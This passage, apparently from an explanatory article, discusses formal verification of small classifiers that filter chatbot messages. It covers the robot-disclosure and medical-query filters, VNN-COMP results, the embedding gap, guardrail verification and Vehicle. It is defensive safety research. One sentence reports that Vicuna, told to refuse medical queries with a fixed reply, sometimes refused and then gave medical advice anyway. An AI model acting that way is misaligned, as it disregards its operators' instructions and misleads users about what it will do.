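| ERAN | Incomplete | Rotated boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | Incomplete | Zonotopes | 55.73% |
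| CORA | Incomplete | Rotated boxes | 29.10% |

Every row used the same classifier, and all but the zonotope row used the same boxes. If the proofs by α,β-CROWN are correct, then for at least 31% of the boxes, the classifier labelled every point correctly but ERAN failed to prove it. Marabou failed to prove it for at least 6%, presumably because it ran out of time. Verifiability therefore depends on the verifier as well as the classifier, and a low rate does not prove that the classifier is bad.

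The group measured higher verifiability with α,β-CROWN than with Marabou, but one passage in the journal version still says that complete methods such as Marabou achieved higher verifiability.

Replacing boxes with zonotopes nearly doubled CORA's rate, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the boxes' empty corners. Casadio and colleagues expect that Marabou and α,β-CROWN would also prove more regions if they accepted zonotopes, but the CORA comparison cannot establish this.

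### What generalisability counts

The 47.67% for the robot questions is the share of reworded questions that fall inside any of the word-based boxes, whether or not a verifier proved anything about that box. The journal version defines this measure using only regions and test sentences, and Casadio and colleagues note that it does not explicitly depend on a network or a verifier. They also state that the generalisability of their regions stays the same after every kind of training. This could not be true if they counted only proved boxes, because training changed which boxes Marabou could prove. Confusingly, they write in the same version that they study the generalisability only of "verifiable subspaces".

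If the variants were spread evenly among the boxes, the proved boxes would hold about 5.6% of them for the baseline (11.69% of 47.67%) and about 21.5% after training on word-based boxes. These estimates are rough because proved boxes are probably smaller than average and so hold fewer sentences, while a sentence in several overlapping boxes needs only one of those boxes to be proved. A later experiment in the paper appears to count only verified boxes, and its best result on the robot questions is 21.65%.

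The test sentences are also easier than real users' questions, because a program made them by altering the same sentences the group had used to build the boxes. The measure therefore shows how well the boxes capture further typos and word changes in known questions, but it is weak evidence of how well they capture questions phrased in a completely new way.

In the group's first attempt, the 29 clustered boxes missed most of the positive test sentences. The harder test set that Gros and colleagues collected from people would be a better check of the newer boxes.

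### The safeNLP benchmark

The group's safeNLP benchmark was still in the main track of VNN-COMP in 2026, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmark's two classifiers have the same small architecture as the baseline, and the group trained both adversarially on semantic boxes built from character, word and Vicuna variants. The competition uses 1,080 randomly chosen boxes and allows 20 seconds for each.

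| Tool | Boxes proved | Counterexamples found | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 96.9% |
| Bright | 278 | 659 | 86.8% |
| NNV | 254 | 645 | 83.2% |
| CORA | 258 | 639 | 83.1% |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 76.2% |

Two tools solved every instance. One of them, Vibecheck, is a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on it. They do not yet require tools to supply proofs that others can check, but neither of the two leading tools received a penalty for a wrong answer on this benchmark. The organisers describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

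For classifiers of this size, the verifier no longer limits how many boxes can be proved. Only 38.7% of the boxes were provable, because each of the others contains at least one point that the classifier gets wrong. Ladner and colleagues do not break the results down by dataset, so it is unclear how many of the 418 proofs concern robot questions.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, first searches for counterexamples by projected gradient descent, then tries to prove the property using bounds alone, without splitting the problem into cases. It completed fewer than half of the possible proofs but found all 662 counterexamples. The group had also used projected gradient descent to find bad points during training, but the trained classifiers still had many errors that a standard search could find. To prove the property for more boxes, the group would need to train the classifiers better,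 draw tighter regions or use an embedding that separates the two classes more clearly.

A counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 failures do not show that either classifier would misclassify anything a person might type.

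## When a proof holds but the meaning is wrong

A verifier works only with numbers, so it can prove that every point in a region gets the same label, but not that the label is right for every sentence embedded there. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the listener is a machine. If both embeddings lie in a region where the verifier has proved that every point is labelled positive, the classifier will flag both sentences, even though flagging the second is a mistake.

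The group attributes this to the embedding gap, the mismatch between regions of the embedding space and the meanings of the sentences in them. Sentences with different meanings can lie close together in that space, and nobody can run the embedding model backwards to list the sentences in a region.

The method therefore assumes that the embedding model places sentences close together only if their meanings are similar, and that perturbing a sentence preserves its meaning. If either assumption fails, a region may contain sentences of the wrong class. The group warns that a specification is more likely to be wrong here than in many other areas of verification, and that most papers on language ignore the problem.

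### How often rephrasing changes the meaning

To test the perturbations, the group sampled 290 pairs of sentences, each an original and a variant. The sample included ten variants for every kind of typo and word change and 50 Vicuna rephrasings per dataset. Two annotators judged whether the meaning was the same, whether the variant was grammatical and whether the original label was still correct. The table shows how often each annotator accepted the label.

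| Variants | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, typos and word changes | 88% | 85% |
| Robot questions, Vicuna rephrasings | 78% | 70% |
| Medical queries, typos and word changes | 90% | 98% |
| Medical queries, Vicuna rephrasings | 88% | 74% |

When Vicuna rephrased the robot questions, the annotators rejected the label in 20% and 24% of cases and were unsure about the rest. The medical rephrasings kept their class more often, but some were bizarre. Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" and "Where did my period go??" into "I seem to have misplaced my period".

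The annotators often disagreed about which variants had kept their label. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was only 0.29. Casadio and colleagues partly blame the ambiguous labels in R-U-A-Robot. The statistic may also be a poor fit, because the annotators recorded "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3. If the group used those codes directly, "yes" and "unsure" counted as a bigger disagreement than "yes" and "no".

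These errors matter because a box always contains the variants that define it. Vicuna produced 12,223 rephrasings of 2,890 positive robot sentences, or about four each. At the annotators' rates, between 2,400 and 2,900 of the rephrasings would have the wrong label, or nearly one per box. This is a rough estimate from a sample of 50, but it suggests bad rephrasings are common.

### Filtering by similarity

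The group tried to remove bad variants automatically using cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The group kept only the variants that scored above 0.6 against their originals. With the smallest embedding model, these were 99% of the word changes to the robot questions, 88% of the typos and 67% of the Vicuna rephrasings.

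The group then rebuilt the boxes and retrained the classifier on them. For the best model on the robot questions, verifiability rose from 15.92% to 21.89%. But filtering also reduced the volume of the boxes by several orders of magnitude, and smaller boxes are easier to verify, so the gain does not show that the remaining sentences are closer in meaning. Generalisability also rose slightly, which the group attributes to a better fit. A simpler explanation is that filtering produced more verified boxes, and the group seems to count only those in this experiment.

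Cosine similarity also relies on the assumption it is supposed to check. If the embedding model wrongly places a sentence about enjoying conversation next to a question about being human, the sentence passes. Negation shows how poorly the score can track meaning. One in six word-level variants, or 2,890 sentences, adds a negation, but the filter removed only 131 word-level variants of any kind, so at least 95% of the negated sentences passed. This does little harm here, since "Are you not a robot?" is still a question about identity, but it could matter a great deal in other applications. The filter also discarded 1,757 typos, although a typo seldom changes what a question means.

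### Counting embedding errors

The group's measure of the remaining problem is the embedding error. For positive regions S₁, …, S_l and a set V of embedded sentences from the other class,

embedding error = (number of regions S_i that contain a member of V) / l

For V, the group used perturbed versions of the negative sentences, 40,270 for the robot dataset and 12,709 for the medical one. It also tried two larger embedding models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the robot questions.

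| Embedding model and classifier | Regions verified | Regions with an error, of 3,400 | Negative variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million, baseline | 2.56% | 1 | 27 |
| 22 million, adversarial training | 15.92% | 1 | 72 |
| 22 million, adversarial training after filtering | 21.89% | 3 | 101 |
| 1.3 billion, baseline | 0.34% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion, adversarial training | 11.27% | 2 | 27 |
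| 2.7 billion, baseline | 0.35% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.7 billion, adversarial training | 11.63% | 1 | 18 |

Five of the seven non-medical settings had at least one error, and the worst had three, or 0.09% of the regions. None of the seven medical settings had any. (The paper's text has "five out of the twelve", but its table lists fourteen settings.) Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but not severe, and that a designer could in theory remove the few affected regions. The rise from one error to three after filtering may be chance, but it is not evidence that filtering removed sentences with the wrong meaning.

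The errors included "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", and "You a liar". Deleting the first word of "Are you a robot?" gives "You a robot?", so the perturbations may have stretched some boxes towards these insults. Another error was "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person". The original question asks whether having feelings makes "you a computer or an actual human", and it is debatable whether that question belongs in the negative class. Some errors may therefore come from the labels rather than the embedding.

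The 0.09% figure is weak evidence that the problem is mild, mainly because the test leaves out bad rephrasings of positive sentences. Vicuna's question about taking pleasure in conversation comes from a positive sentence, so the group's test treats it as positive. The metric is meant to capture failures of both assumptions, but the group applied it in a way that cannot detect this one. Verified boxes may contain fewer bad rephrasings than other boxes, but nobody has counted.

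The group's counting method also favours a low error rate. Only verified regions seem to count as errors, but the percentage is calculated over all 3,400 regions. Three errors among the filtered model's roughly 740 verified regions is a rate of 0.4%. A negative sentence can lie in a verified region only if the classifier mislabels it. The group appears to have made the test variants from its training sentences, which the classifier had already learned to label as negative, so few errors were likely.

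A region can have a low embedding error simply because few new sentences of either class fall inside it. The verified boxes may contain little beyond the variants used to build them, since the 44,013 positive variants in this experiment match the number the group generated for the boxes before filtering.

The medical result has a similar weakness. Its 12,709 messages are variants of only 1,052 sentences, and variants of one sentence tend to lie close together. If they had been independent messages from real users, zero errors would have given 95% confidence that the true error rate was below about 0.024%. A better test would use new messages from real conversations and have people check the rephrasings inside the verified boxes.

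### The filter and the chatbot behind it

Casadio and colleagues propose a filter in which a simple rule-based system gives a controlled reply to every message the classifier flags, and the chatbot answers the rest. The group tolerates false alarms to avoid missed questions, as it did when it merged the ambiguous examples into the positive class.

This tolerance leads to more false alarms, and a chatbot that keeps interrupting to say it is a machine would be hard to use. On the ordinary test set, the adversarially trained classifier had a recall of 98.94% and a precision of 85.07% after filtering, compared with 91.29% and 95.68% for the baseline. With equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, this means it missed about 1% of the questions instead of 9%, but flagged about 17% of the other sentences instead of 4%. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary conversation,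 because the dataset contains many deliberate near misses. With the largest embedding model and no filtering of the variants, recall reached 99.80%, but the classifier flagged about two thirds of the negative sentences.

An embedding error in this design produces a false alarm. The same error would be more dangerous if a designer used verified regions to mark messages as safe, because a harmful message inside one could then be verified as safe and let through. The group's relaxed view of embedding errors therefore depends on verifying only the class that the filter must catch.

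The proof rules out missed questions only inside the verified regions, which contained at most 21.65% of the positive robot variants. Outside them, detecting a question depends on the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The group therefore suggests using the classifier together with the verified regions, to catch questions that fall outside them.

However, a separate check of the regions would not catch anything that the classifier misses, because the classifier by definition flags every point in a verified region. A designer who only wanted to flag everything inside the boxes could compare each embedding with the bounds of each box, without a classifier or a proof. The proof is more useful before deployment, as evidence that the classifier does not miss points near known questions.

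Chatbots are too large to verify, so the group verifies a small filter instead. This does not show what the chatbot itself would reply, but that reply is irrelevant for every message the filter catches, because the filter bypasses the chatbot. Bypassing it completely has some support, since when the group told Vicuna to refuse medical queries with a fixed sentence, Vicuna sometimes gave the refusal and then offered medical advice anyway.

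That answer works for the questions the filter catches, but the chatbot still replies to the ones it misses. The chatbot might also claim to be human without being asked. And a filter that reads one message at a time may not recognise "So are you one?" after a conversation about robots. Casadio and colleagues mention that developers also place guardrails on a model's output, and they plan to explore whether their method could work there. This seems promising for disclosure, because an output filter could catch a false claim to be human whatever prompted it.

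### Verifying larger guardrails

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to guardrail classifiers, which screen language models' messages for harmful content. The team say they adapted ANTONIO's hyper-rectangles, and one of them, Luca Arnaboldi, also co-wrote ANTONIO. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

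The team verified only the last step of each classifier. By then, the large model has already turned the prompt into a vector x, and the final layer computes a score σ(w · x + b), where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1. The classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Since σ always rises, the lowest score in a box lies where w · x + b is smallest. If the box runs from l_i to u_i in dimension i, that minimum is

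z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is 0, and the box runs from 1 to 2 in the first dimension and from 0 to 1 in the second. The minimum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so every point in the box scores above a threshold of 0.5. The calculation takes one pass through the dimensions and is exact, so the method needs no separate verifier.

The team built box-shaped regions from 10,000 harmful prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset of hate speech. It tried one large box and several smaller ones for each classifier. In every configuration, at least one box contained a point that the classifier failed to flag.

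Kezins and colleagues report that some of the harmful prompts used to build the regions already scored far below the thresholds, which makes this result less surprising. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. A region that encloses every prompt cannot pass verification if the classifier gets one of them wrong, and ordinary testing would have revealed the same failures.

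The final layer is simple enough that boxes are also unnecessary. Its threshold forms a flat boundary, so if every harmful example is on the correct side, every point in their convex hull is too. Testing the examples therefore proves the result for the whole hull, and a box only adds extra space around it. This shortcut does not work for the Heriot-Watt group's classifier, because its hidden layer can bend the boundary.

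The embedding gap appears here too. The team measured how well its regions excluded 100 harmless prompts and called this specification precision. For a single box, it was 56% for GPT-2 and 89% for Llama, so by the paper's definition, 44% and 11% of the harmless prompts fell inside the supposedly harmful region. Llama's box also contained only 23% of the harmful prompts held back for testing. These figures are much worse than the Heriot-Watt group's embedding error, but they describe huge boxes around thousands of prompts, whether or not the boxes were verified.

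Kezins and colleagues also modelled the harmful prompts as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and calculated how much of each mixture the classifier would flag. At the thresholds that best balanced false alarms against missed harmful prompts, it would flag 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raised its share to 100% but reduced its precision on the test prompts from 93% to 63%. The flagged shares are calculated from the fitted mixtures, so they are only as accurate as the fit to real harmful prompts.

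The method can handle a classifier built on a model with eight billion parameters because it leaves almost all of them out of the proof. The proof doesn't cover how the model turns a new prompt into a vector. The team also cannot convert a counterexample back into text.

### The embedding gap in Vehicle

Komendantskaya also uses the term "embedding gap" outside work on natural language. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, uses it for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about a neural network with proofs about the system around it. Vehicle is a language for writing specifications that a computer can translate for training tools, verifiers and proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs).

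The paper divides the full proof into three statements. Let f be the network, e the function that turns real inputs into numbers, u the function that turns the network's output back into something meaningful, and s the rest of the system. Then one must prove

Ξ(f)

for every g, Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)

for every h, Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h))

Here Ξ is a property of the network's numbers, Φ is a property stated in meaningful terms, and Ψ is the desired property of the whole system. A verifier can prove the top line, and a proof assistant can prove the bottom one. The middle line crosses the embedding gap.

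In the paper's example, a network steers a car in a crosswind. The embedding converts a position x, between −4 and 4 metres from the centre of the road, into (x + 4)/8. Positions within 3.25 metres of the centre become numbers between about 0.094 and 0.906. Every number p in that interval corresponds to exactly one position, 8p − 4, so a proof about the interval is also a proof about those positions on the road.

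Even with simple inputs, a verifier can end up checking numbers that don't correspond to any real input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of encoding "Yes" as 0 and "No" as 1. A verifier can check the two values separately, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many options. The usual shortcut is to check the whole interval from 0 to 1, which includes meaningless values such as 0.97. Komendantskaya and her co-authors list Vehicle as the only existing tool that at least partially addresses the embedding gap.

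For the chatbot, the middle statement would have to cover every sentence that asks whether the system is human. Nobody has a formal definition of that set, and the embedding is a network with millions of parameters instead of a short formula. Casadio and colleagues argue there is "no hope" of a perfect embedding function, because no general procedure can compute whether two sentences mean the same thing. They therefore try to measure and reduce the gap, whereas Vehicle can close it when someone can write down both the embedding and the property.

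Komendantskaya has presented both lines of work in talks. At a seminar in Edinburgh, *Mind Your Language*, Komendantskaya, Casadio and Dinkar opened with the example of the duty to disclose. A more recent talk, announced by the University of Oxford, covered Vehicle and the control of physical systems. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) connect Vehicle to four proof assistants and prove that the car and a medical device stay safe indefinitely. *Vancomycert* (2026) applies Vehicle to drug delivery, with specifications written in clinical values. The inputs in these cases are measurements with known units, so the researchers can state exactly which real situations a region represents.
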